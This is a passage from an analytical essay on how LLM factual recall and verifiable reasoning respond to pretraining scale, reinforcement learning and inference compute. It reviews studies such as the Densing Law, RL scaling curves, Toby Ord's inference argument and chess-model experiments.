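Developers have become much better at getting performance out of small models. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this with "capability density", a model's ability per parameter relative to reference models, and attributes its rise to better data, algorithms and architecture. According to Li, the law implies that ability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. At that pace, a new model would match one ten times its size from about a year earlier.

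If the law applied to facts, scores on Li's benchmark would rise quickly among models of the same size. In this part of the analysis, scores rise by 14.9 points with a tenfold increase in parameters, or about 4.5 points with a doubling. A doubling of density every 3.5 months should therefore add about 1.3 points a month. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at fixed size rose by an estimated 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). Over the whole period, the estimated gain is about 4 points, compared with the more than 40 expected under the law.

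The replication had refitted this trend on the first version's data. It allowed for differences between developers and model families, left out the open models on the sorting ladder and the variants that reason before answering, and scored the tiers with and without the floor at zero. The trend always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero.

Li ran the same comparison on scores that developers had published for other benchmarks. The table converts the monthly trends to yearly ones.

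| Benchmark | Open models | R² with log size | Points gained per year at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 93 | 0.91 | 1 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 24 |

The more a test depends on reasoning, the faster its scores rose at a fixed parameter count, and the less size alone explains them. This is some of the best evidence for the weak form of the hypothesis. A single general factor doesn't easily explain it, because if new methods raised one overall ability, recall should have risen along with GPQA. Ceiling or floor effects can't explain the flat recall trend, because the seven tiers keep most models' scores well away from 0% and 100%. However, the SimpleQA row covers only ten models, and developers choose which scores to publish.

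This finding limits the scope of the Densing Law, but Li goes too far in calling it a falsification. The law concerns performance on widely used benchmarks, and on those the same data agree with it quite well. The finding also can't show that RL caused the gains on GPQA, because developers changed their pretraining data, fine-tuning and use of longer answers over the same years.

The flat trend also poses a problem for the hypothesis. To the extent that developers trained newer models of a given size on more text, they spent more pretraining compute on them, yet recall of rare facts hardly changed. This suggests that knowledge follows pretraining scale when scale is measured in parameters, but less clearly when it is measured in FLOP.

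### Storage without the arithmetic

Mixture-of-experts models allow a more direct comparison because they store far more parameters than they use on any one token. Across the 41 in Li's sample, total parameters explain 67% of the variance in scores and active parameters explain 41%. Smith and colleagues plotted mixture-of-experts models by total size and found that they followed the same trend as dense models (R² of 0.71 for 28 models).

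Two hypothetical models each use 32 billion parameters per token and train on 15 trillion tokens, so pretraining each takes about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One is dense, with 32 billion parameters in total, and the other is a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion. Li's line predicts recall of 48% for the dense model and 72% for the other, a difference of 24 points at equal pretraining compute.

The advantage of total over active parameters is probably smaller than those two percentages suggest. Active counts in the sample fall in a fairly narrow range, mostly between 10 and 40 billion, which limits how much they can explain. In the replication, when each measure was used to predict the size of a model left out of the fit, the typical error was only about 13% larger for active parameters. The ranking still fits the storage argument, because an expert that the router skips on most tokens retains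 what it learned on the others.

What recall follows, then, seems to be the room for facts and how often the training text repeats them. FLOP is a decent proxy for this as long as developers build similar models, since more compute usually buys more parameters or more text. It becomes a poor one when they change the number of experts. (How to divide a fixed budget between parameters and text is a separate problem, which comes up again when the effects of the training stages have to be pulled apart.)

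### Refusals, "Pro" versions and thinking

The strong form of the hypothesis also holds that later training and longer answers do not affect recall. Measured recall, at least, can change a great deal in post-training, and sometimes it falls. In Li's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scores 51.1%. Refusals count as wrong answers, and on the fifth tier the older model declines to answer 15% of the questions, while the newer one declines 85%. Taken at face value, the 21.5-point drop in score would imply that the newer model is more than twenty times smaller.

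Post-training probably taught the model to decline to answer when unsure. Anthropic is unlikely to have removed that many facts, though the scores can't prove that the model still knows the answers. Anyone who uses recall to measure the effect of pretraining has to account for this, because a change in how often a model declines to answer can affect its score more than a tenfold change in size.

The results for OpenAI's "Pro" versions come closer to what the hypothesis predicts. Li presumes that these versions differ from the standard models mainly in stronger post-training and more computation per answer. The Pro versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 score only about 1 point higher than the standard ones, though GPT-5.4 Pro gains 5.5 points. OpenAI doesn't disclose what it changed, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

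A cleaner comparison uses models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, because the parameters stay the same and only inference compute differs. Li compared 30 such pairs and found that reasoning raised scores by an average of 2.3 points. The effect varied widely, apparently because some models refuse more often when they reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11. The gains were largest on moderately obscure facts and disappeared on the most obscure.

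*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) found larger effects with a different measure, pass@*k*, which is the share of questions for which at least one of *k* answers is correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B answered two sets of 1,000 factual questions, up to 100 times per question. Thinking raised pass@*k* for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The gap between answering with and without thinking often widened as *k* grew, so thinking produced correct answers that the models rarely gave without it, even over many attempts.

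This seems odd at first, because questions that need only a single fact leave nothing to reason through. They make up about 90% of one set, a cleaned version of SimpleQA, and all of the other. Questions labelled as complex didn't benefit more than simple ones.

Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. To test whether extra computation alone helps, they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on the SimpleQA questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the others. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation. On the SimpleQA questions, filler helped only up to about 2,000 tokens, and beyond that it lowered accuracy.

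Meaningless filler never gave the full benefit of real reasoning. The rest seems to come from related facts that the model recalls while reasoning. The researchers extracted those facts, removed statements that revealed the answer, and gave the list to the model with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k. However, when the model invented facts in its reasoning, its final answer was also more likely to be wrong.

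So inference compute can change which stored facts a model produces, but it can't supply a fact the model never stored. This may be why Li saw no gain on the rarest facts.

### Can RL teach a model to remember?

Experiments on RL and recall are recent. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier researchers applied RL to question answering only when the model could consult outside sources.

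In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used RL to reward models for answering factual questions correctly and directly, with no intermediate reasoning steps. They also removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. The models couldn't pass the test by memorising answers during RL, so any improvement had to come from facts they already stored.

Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved by about 10 points on average across three sets of questions. The largest gains were on Natural Questions, where Llama 3.1 8B went from 30% to 46%. On SimpleQA, which asks about much rarer facts, nothing meaningful happened. Llama went from 5.4% to 4.7%, OLMo 2 from 3.6% to 4.3% and Qwen2.5 from 4.2% to 3.9%. (The paper's headline figure, an average relative gain of 27%, matches the average over all four sets. Without SimpleQA it would be about 36%.)

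Learning what kind of answer a benchmark accepts might explain part of such a gain. It can't explain all of it, because training on one set of questions also raised scores on the others, again with the exception of SimpleQA. Fine-tuning on correct answers and taking a majority vote over 32 answers both raised scores much less than RL did.

The results for several sizes of Qwen2.5 make it possible to compare RL with scale directly. These are the scores on Natural Questions:

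| Parameters | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 21.4% | 34.1% | 12.7 |
| 14 billion | 25.2% | 41.9% | 16.6 |
| 32 billion | 27.9% | 42.1% | 14.1 |
| 72 billion | 34.6% | 49.6% | 15.0 |

On this test, the smallest model does almost as well after a short round of RL as a model ten times larger does without it. Size still matters, since the 72-billion-parameter model leads the smallest by about 15 points when both have had the same RL.

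These results also show no sign that the effects of pretraining and RL multiply. If we convert scores to ability by inverting a logistic curve with a slope of 1, RL adds 0.64, 0.76, 0.63 and 0.62 units of ability, from the smallest model to the largest. The gain hardly depends on the model's starting ability. The data cover only one model family and one benchmark of fairly common facts, so we can infer little about mathematics from them.

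Yang and colleagues then looked at where the gains came from by sampling 128 answers to each test question before RL. Among questions the model had at first got wrong, RL fixed about 84% of those with at least 65 correct samples, about 52% of those with 9 to 16, and between 6% and 13% of those with none. Even the facts in that last group may already have been in the model, because an answer with a 0.5% chance of appearing in each sample is more likely than not to be missing from all 128.

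The original models could usually find the same answers if they had enough attempts. After RL, one or two answers did as well as 16 or 32 before it, but with 256 attempts the advantage mostly disappeared. RL had moved correct answers from the bottom of the model's list of guesses to the top. (This differs from what thinking does in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, where the advantage often grew with more attempts.)

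The most useful training questions were those for which none of the 128 samples was correct. They made up about 18% of the training data, and training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. During training, the models occasionally produced a correct answer to one of these questions, and the reward then made that answer more likely. This process probably reaches its limit on SimpleQA, because the models almost never produce a right name for RL to reward.

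RL raised recall scores by 10 points or more with pretraining fixed, so the strong form is wrong as a claim about scores. It is still consistent with these experiments as a claim about which facts a model contains, because the results don't require RL or thinking to have added any. Scores on a benchmark of fairly common facts depend both on which facts the model contains and on how well it retrieves them, so they will respond to post-training. Benchmarks of rare facts, such as SimpleQA, are a better measure of what the model learned in pretraining, provided that it attempts the questions.

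## Does verifiable reasoning follow reinforcement learning and inference compute?

Scores on rare facts barely moved when researchers added RL or let models reason for longer. If the separate-inputs hypothesis is right, scores on competition mathematics should improve a lot from both while pretraining stays fixed. Experiments on single models largely confirm this. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from RL itself rather than from the longer answers that RL makes useful, and whether any of the gain carries over to problems without checkable answers.

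### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

An RL run repeats one loop thousands of times: sample several answers, check them, and reinforce those that beat the group's average. In GRPO, a widely used version, the strength of the push on each answer is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one.

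In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran such a loop on about 52,000 mathematics problems. A typical update used 48 problems with 16 answers each. More RL compute here means more passes over the same problems, although the researchers dropped any problem that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. Of the 80 GPUs in a typical run, 64 only generated answers. An update takes three times as much arithmetic per token as generating answers, but chips are inefficient when they generate text one token at a time. Several of these studies measure compute in GPU-hours, which are therefore only a rough guide to FLOP.

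RL can raise a score in two ways. The model may choose better steps, so that an answer of the same length is right more often. It may also learn to use a longer answer well, for instance by checking a result and starting again when the check fails. Khatri and colleagues showed the second effect by varying the cap on answer length during training. When they raised it from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, scores rose more slowly at first but ended up higher. Each round of training takes more compute with longer answers, and the extra length raises scores only after the model has learned to use it.

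### How far RL takes a fixed model

Khatri and colleagues summarise a whole run with one curve:

score = R₀ + (*A* − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / *C*)^*B*)

*C* is the RL compute used and R₀ is the score before RL. *A* is the ceiling, which the score would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the score climbs. On a logarithmic compute axis, this is the logistic curve again, except that it levels off at *A* instead of 100%.

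The largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, out of more than 400,000 for the whole study. With the run's fitted *B* of 1.70, the model makes half its gain by C_mid, 76% by twice that compute, 91% by four times and 98% by ten times.

To test the curve, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 hours and let the run continue. This fit predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the later scores stayed close to the forecast. A fit to the entire run gave 65.5%, within the 2-point margin of error they had estimated from three repeated runs. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse, predicting a ceiling of 100% from the same first half of the run. The method also worked on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, where a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours stayed accurate up to 45,000 hours.

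These forecasts were made under favourable conditions, though. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and the forecasts reached only two or three times beyond the fitted compute. Each ceiling also applies to only one combination of model, training method and answer length. Scout needed only a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute to overtake it. In one comparison, computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, a difference that RL compute alone would not have predicted. Shen and colleagues also found that a base model's pretraining loss strongly predicts its score after a given amount of RL.

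Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a different curve to 63 RL-trained models based on Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They found that the logarithm of the error rate, the share of problems a model gets wrong, falls in a straight line as the logarithm of RL compute rises. If the slope were 0.1, for example, ten times more RL compute would multiply the error rate by 0.79, so a model that failed half the problems would fail 40%. The line is steeper for larger models, though the slope changes little above 32 billion parameters. The curve fits the data closely (R² above 0.99), and the same form also fits Llama 3 models.

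This law implies that the error rate eventually falls to zero. It has the same form as the power law that predicted 100% for a run that levelled off near 65%, so it probably describes how performance improves but not where it levels off. Tan and colleagues also limited answers to 4,096 tokens, so their gains mostly show what RL does for fairly short answers. Within that limit, the amount of training mattered more than the variety of problems. Reusing a smaller set of problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, but 100 passes caused overfitting.

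A ceiling is hard to locate from a shorter run. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps, then fitted both the curve with a ceiling and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two fitted almost equally well. When training continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute, a run on mathematics alone followed the straight line more closely, while a run on mathematics and code began to level off.

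The fitted ceilings can't support strong conclusions in such cases. Cheng and colleagues fit the same scores from the combined run on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and got a ceiling of 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. The model had already reached 36.7% by step 200, so the first ceiling allows a further gain of 11.8 percentage points and the second only 1.3.

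Developers report similar trends at larger scale. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes performance on the training problems rising linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, and performance on unseen tasks also improving smoothly. This is a company's account of its own product, so the controlled experiments are better evidence. Those experiments held pretraining fixed, and more RL still raised competition mathematics scores substantially.

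### What o1 was worth in pretraining compute

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent model to combine this kind of training with long reasoning. Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, would have needed to match it. Epoch used a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores across OpenAI's GPT models to find the amount of compute that corresponds to o1's score. Dividing that amount by GPT-4o's actual pretraining compute gives the gain.

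The estimated gain was about 9 times on GPQA Diamond. It was also on the order of 10 times on the hardest MATH problems and on a mock version of AIME, though plausible values across all the comparisons ranged from 1 to 100. OpenAI's models gained more on the mock AIME than on MATH, while Anthropic's Claude models gained more on MATH. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking gained four times as much on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

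That difference between AIME and GPQA fits the weak form of the hypothesis, since AIME needs less remembered knowledge. The existence of an exchange rate also counts against the strong form. If pretraining did nothing for mathematics, no amount of it could have brought GPT-4o up to o1's level, and the curve would have been flat. (The GPT models differed in more than compute, so this is a correlation and not an experiment.)

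Epoch AI acknowledges several weaknesses in its estimate. OpenAI hasn't confirmed which model o1 was built on, and the curves are based on few models. Newer GPT models also had better pretraining methods, but Epoch AI attributes all their progress to compute when drawing the curve. This overstates the effect of extra compute, so the estimate may be too low. The gain also combines the effects of training and longer answers.

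Epoch AI tried to separate the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run with and without extended thinking. Assuming the newer model is the older one plus reasoning training, the two contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about three from each. But even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of the gain attributed to training probably came from longer answers.

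The estimate describes early reasoning models, which Epoch AI thinks took less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. RL has since come to use much more compute. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3, and a similar one from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. A gain worth ten times the pretraining compute from a small amount of RL doesn't show how much the next tenfold increase in RL will add. Newer reasoning models are also harder to pair with an ordinary predecessor. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, for example, which would change the result.

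### Ord's case for inference

In October 2025, Toby Ord argued that most of the benefit of RL comes from letting models think for longer. He noted that when a base model becomes a reasoning model, its score improves somewhat at a fixed length, but improves more when its chains of reasoning are about 30 times longer. The developer does the RL training once, but the longer reasoning takes extra compute for every answer.

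His main evidence was two OpenAI charts of o1's AIME scores, one against RL compute and one against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but each axis spanned a factor of about 100. A later chart added o3 and extended the range of RL compute. The last column of this table gives his readings converted to ability by inverting a logistic curve with a slope of 1.

| Increase | AIME score | Gain in ability |
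|---|---|---|
| 100 times more inference compute | 20% to 80% | 2.8 |
| 100 times more RL compute (o1) | 33% to 66% | 1.4 |
| 10,000 times more RL compute (o1 and o3) | 26% to 88% | 3.0 |

RL thus needed twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference did for the same gain, and the conversion shows that the percentage scale doesn't cause this difference. Ten times as much RL compute is therefore worth about three times as many tokens. Ord checked this against charts in which o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3.

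His next calculation was much more speculative. Earlier estimates had treated 100 times more training compute as equivalent to 1,000 times more inference compute, and 100 times is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. He doubled the number of tenfold increases from three to six, which gives a million times more RL compute for the same step. Developers couldn't afford that, because once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL multiplies the total training bill by 5.5.

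The estimate of a million is very sensitive to its inputs. If RL needed one and a half times as many tenfold increases as inference, instead of twice as many, the estimate would be about 32,000. On the curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their largest run, about five times more RL compute takes the model from 20% to 80% of its total gain. This isn't directly comparable with the 10,000-fold increase on OpenAI's chart, because the gain ends near a 65% ceiling and comes from one narrow set of problems. But the two figures are far enough apart that it would be unwise to apply one developer's slope to other models.

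Ord explained the poor scaling by pointing out that RL gives a model very little information per FLOP, because a long answer is graded only once. A critic replied that if this disadvantage were a constant factor, it would shift the curve sideways without making it flatter. Ord accepted this, and the exchange produced a better candidate explanation. If answers grow longer in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times more compute then allows only ten times more steps, which halves the slope of the curve.

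Another critic argued that RL raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping, so a model with little RL couldn't catch up however many tokens it wrote. Ord agreed that RL makes long reasoning possible, but replied that his point was about whether the compute is spent in training or at inference. I think both are right, and they disagree partly about how to attribute the gain. If a model needs RL to use 30 times more tokens, and needs those tokens to benefit fully from RL, then the gain, like the rectangle's area in the first section, can't be uniquely divided between RL and the extra tokens.

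Developers can also deliberately shift the balance between the two effects of RL. Meta penalised long thinking when it trained Muse Spark with RL. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by writing more, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again by lengthening its answers. The middle phase shows the first effect of RL, since the model got more out of each token. Ord's ratio comes from models that OpenAI may have trained with different incentives.

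### One trained model, several scores

A trained model's score on a reasoning test can vary widely with the inference compute it uses. On the slope Ord read from the o1 chart, a model that scores 20% with a small inference budget would score 50% with ten times as much compute and 80% with a hundred times as much, with no change to its parameters. For many combinations of model and benchmark, the score rises more slowly or levels off before 80%, so the curve has to be measured separately for each.

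Li's comparisons showed that extra thinking helps much less with recalling obscure facts. This contrast is one of the better reasons to treat inference compute as a separate input. A single capability score per model can't represent this difference, because more thinking improves the same model's results a lot on AIME and hardly at all on the Hunan Normal University questions. Giving each thinking setting its own score, as Ho and colleagues did for some models, corrects the AIME prediction but also predicts a gain in recall that mostly doesn't happen.

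Comparisons between models have the same problem. By Ord's reading, o1 matches o3 when it uses three times as many tokens, so a table that lists o1 at high effort and o3 at low effort could make the two models look equally good. Burnham kept only each model's best score, which avoids some of these misleading comparisons, but the best score still depends on how much computation someone was willing to pay for.

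Time is a poor substitute for token counts because models can also work in parallel. Meta reports that Muse Spark scores 58% on Humanity's Last Exam in a mode where several agents reason about a problem at once. If ten agents each write 10,000 tokens, they use about ten times the FLOP of one agent, even if the user waits no longer. Forecasters therefore need the total token count for every score, which published results often omit.

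### Does the skill transfer?

Verifiable reasoning doesn't appear to be one ability, although the hypothesis treats it as one. If it were, RL on mathematics should also help with code and logic puzzles, whose answers a program can check just as easily. After RL on mathematics, Tan and colleagues' models improved on four mathematics benchmarks they hadn't trained on, from grade-school problems to AIME, but gained only marginally on programming and science questions. The larger models got worse at zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who owns what.

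Cheng and colleagues got more varied results when they trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The table shows some of the models' scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 14.3% → 33.1% | 25.9% → 28.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
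| GPQA Diamond | Science | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| HEAD-QA | Healthcare questions | 36.1% → 37.0% | 39.2% → 38.7% |
| ToolUse | Using software tools | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

Outside mathematics, the two models' scores often moved in opposite directions. The Qwen model was a base model, while the Gemma model had already gone through post-training, so some of Qwen's gains may just reflect a base model learning to answer questions properly. Scores on HEAD-QA, the most knowledge-heavy test in the table, changed by less than a point for both models. That agrees with the hypothesis, but Cheng and colleagues scored the test by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the options, so the models could not reason in writing.

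The training mix mattered too. Adding 5,000 coding problems raised the Qwen model's AIME 2024 score from 33.1% to 46.2%, a larger gain than on programming. AIME has only 30 problems a year and these are single training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that total RL compute is too coarse a measure, and that a forecaster needs to know what the developer used it for.

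Cheng and colleagues attribute the uneven transfer to a change in strategy. They sorted the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions by main approach and found that RL reduced the average number of approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66. For example, a model might try an exhaustive search 30% of the time and algebra otherwise on a puzzle that only the search can solve. If training on mathematics makes it favour algebra and search only 10% of the time, its score drops from 30% to 10%, even though it can still search as well as before. The same shift would help on a problem that needed algebra.

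A model can acquire verifiable reasoning without any RL of its own. The same researchers fine-tuned the Qwen model on 40,000 worked solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 14.3% to 63.0%, well above what RL achieved, but it got much worse at programming and following instructions. Someone judging by this model's own RL compute, which is zero, would wrongly predict a poor mathematics score, because the skill came from the larger model and whatever compute its developer had spent on it.

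Both transfer studies relied on automatic scoring, so they provide no evidence about work that can't be checked automatically, such as writing a good story. Epoch AI's comparisons offer a little evidence about such work. Reasoning models outperformed their ordinary counterparts on about 90% of the benchmarks it tracks, usually by more than 5 points, but they showed barely any advantage on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI also reportedly found minimal gains in personal writing and editing for an early version of o1. However, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative answers to open-ended questions.

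Epoch AI points out that the 90% figure makes reasoning models look better than they are, because people who build benchmarks prefer tasks with clear answers, and this training works best on those tasks. Developers have also worked especially hard on mathematics and code. A large gain on AIME could therefore come from the ease of checking answers, the amount of relevant training, or both. Researchers should be able to separate these two causes as developers apply RL to tasks that are hard to check, which OpenAI said it had begun to do in its work on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

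## Can the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning be separated?

Most RL experiments so far have started from a base model that a company had already pretrained. The researchers could choose how much RL to add but couldn't control the pretraining, so they couldn't cleanly measure how the gain from RL depends on it. Measuring that requires training many models from scratch and controlling both the pretraining and the RL. This is too expensive at the scale of commercial models, so the researchers who have tried it used small models, and the most systematic experiment used chess.

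### Chess models with both inputs under control

Shen and colleagues pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only sequences of moves, written in a vocabulary of 81 tokens. Fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations of a game before choosing a move. In the RL stage, the models attempted chess puzzles and received a reward only for a complete solution. The researchers ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL at four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, with the same fine-tuning recipe each time.

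Within each run, the score rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of RL compute. (The curve with a ceiling from the previous section looks straight in its middle stretch, and most of these runs stopped before levelling off.) All the runs together gave this law:

score = *f*(*L*) + *B* × log₁₀(*C* / 10²⁰)

*C* is the RL compute in FLOP, and *L* is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it hasn't seen. *f*(*L*) is the score at 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, the top of the tested range. *B* is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

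For puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the fitted *f*(*L*) is 0.031 + 129.9 × e^(−12.85 × *L*). If better pretraining lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.45, the predicted score rises from 24% to 43% with no extra RL. More RL evidently didn't make up for weak pretraining, because the ranking of models by loss matched their ranking by score more closely as RL continued. The rank correlation was 0.93 at the lowest RL compute and 0.99 at the highest.

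This result refutes the strong form of the separate-inputs hypothesis. Chess puzzles are a verifiable-reasoning task, and more pretraining raised scores a lot when RL compute was held fixed. The fitted ceilings were also higher for runs with lower pretraining loss. They ranged from 12% to 47%, though only the 20-million-parameter runs went on long enough to estimate them.

The slope *B* also rose with the amount of pretraining text (the correlation between *B* and the logarithm of that amount was 0.84). When the researchers refitted the law, leaving out one model size each time, ten times more pretraining text added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to *B*, while ten times more parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

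The multiplying view predicts a steeper slope on better base models, but the measured slopes are in percentage points, and the logistic curve alone could make them steeper. Suppose ten times more RL compute always adds 0.5 units of ability. A model that starts at 10% then gains 5.5 points, and one that starts at 30% gains 11.4. The fitted *f*(*L*) exceeds 50% only when the loss is below 0.44, close to the estimated minimum of 0.41, so most of the models were probably on the lower half of the curve, where better models gain more points from the same increase in ability. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models had low slopes because they were already near the top of the scale. The chess results therefore establish that pretraining raises the level of the RL curve, but are weaker evidence that it makes RL more effective.

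The law predicts well within the tested range. When the researchers left out one run and predicted its whole RL curve from its size and amount of pretraining text, the typical error was 1.9 points. When they left out all the runs of the largest size, the error on those runs was 4.8 points. This second figure is a better guide to how far the law can be trusted for larger models.

### Dividing a fixed budget

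A developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between pretraining and RL. Shen and colleagues looked for the split with the highest score at each budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share in the best split rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With small budgets, it was better to improve the base model first.

A simplified calculation shows why the share rises. If each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds *a* points and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds *b* points, the best RL share is

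RL share = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, RL should get 20% of the budget. Pretraining adds less as the model improves, and once *a* has fallen to 5, RL's best share is about 29%. These numbers are invented, but the fitted chess law gives similar shares, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. Missing the best split by a few percentage points has almost no effect on scores.

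This advice applies to pass@1, the score on a single attempt. With 16 attempts per puzzle (pass@16), RL helped the 20-million-parameter model, but the larger models' scores stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell. Adding compute to pretraining often raised pass@16 more than adding the same amount to RL.

### What chess can say about language

Pretraining made a large difference in the chess experiment, even though chess is unusual in requiring almost no knowledge of the world. This makes the benefit harder to explain by the knowledge pretraining supplies than it would be in mathematics, where pretraining might help a language model only by supplying definitions and theorems.

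The chess models, however, did all their pretraining on the game they were later tested on, whereas a language model is pretrained mostly on text about things other than competition mathematics. The chess results might therefore show only that practice at a task helps with that task, whichever stage it comes in. They also can't test the part of the hypothesis about knowledge, because there were no facts to recall. Shen and colleagues say that their numbers describe a controlled setting and aren't predictions for language models.

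The same pattern appeared on text, in a language model with about 1 billion parameters. Fourteen versions of the model, saved after between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, went through the same fine-tuning and then RL on mathematics problems. Lower pretraining loss again went with a higher score after RL, and the slope again rose with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. But 70% of the pretraining text came from a collection of mathematical web pages, so this model too had already been trained on the subject used in RL. The experiment also can't separate the effects of tokens and pretraining compute, because it used only one model size and the two rose together.

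### Pretraining is at least two inputs

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, separated model size from the amount of training data by holding pretraining compute fixed. With their smallest budget, 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, they could train a model with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens or one with 400 million parameters on 2.5 billion. They trained models of many sizes at each of nine budgets and looked for the size that did best on factual questions and the size that did best on code. They used code as a stand-in for reasoning, which is harder to define.

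The optimal model for factual questions had more parameters than a standard scaling law recommends for general text, while the optimal model for code used more training text than the law recommends. This pattern appeared in the first group of benchmarks and in a second group that the researchers had set aside to check it.

The mix of text could have caused this, because about 58% was rich in facts and only 20% was code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the share of code from about 11% to over 80%, and the share of factual text from 22% to 85%, at the smallest budget. For both skills, the best model size was larger when the text contained more relevant material. But at equal shares, the best model for factual questions still had more parameters than the best model for code. They suggest that facts are harder to compress, which fits the limit on how many facts a parameter can store.

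The difference may matter less for large models. The best model size for predicting general web text differed from the best size for predicting code by more than 30% at the smallest compute budget, but by only a little over 10% at the three largest. The researchers also measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, not whether it could produce that answer. Much of predicting code is getting routine syntax right, so loss on code is a fairly loose measure of reasoning.

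Even so, pretraining compute clearly isn't a single input for the purposes of the hypothesis, because at the same FLOP a developer can shift a model towards facts or towards code by changing its size or its training text. At the smallest budget, putting more code in the text improved code prediction more than moving to the next larger budget did. None of these models had any RL, so any reasoning the code benchmarks measure came from pretraining alone.

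### Where each stage levels off

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 language models from scratch, mainly with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and varied each stage of training separately. They split pretraining into two phases, first on general educational web pages and then, for most models, on up to about 50 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text. Fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems followed.

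General pretraining stopped helping much at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model solved 8% of the mathematics problems by majority vote over 16 answers when pretrained on 20 billion tokens of web text, 15% with 80 billion and 17% with 320 billion. RL raised these scores, but the scores after RL levelled off at the same point in pretraining.

The mathematical text had a much larger effect. A model trained without it solved 6% of a set of grade-school problems after fine-tuning. One trained on 42 billion tokens of it, mixed with 8 billion tokens of general text to limit forgetting, solved 21%. The benefit levelled off after about 32 billion mathematical tokens.

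RL's gains also grew with the amount of mathematical text the model had trained on beforehand. Without any such text, RL sometimes left the model worse than fine-tuning alone did, by both majority vote and pass@16. This is close to the multiplying view, since the same RL can help a lot or do harm depending on the model's earlier training.

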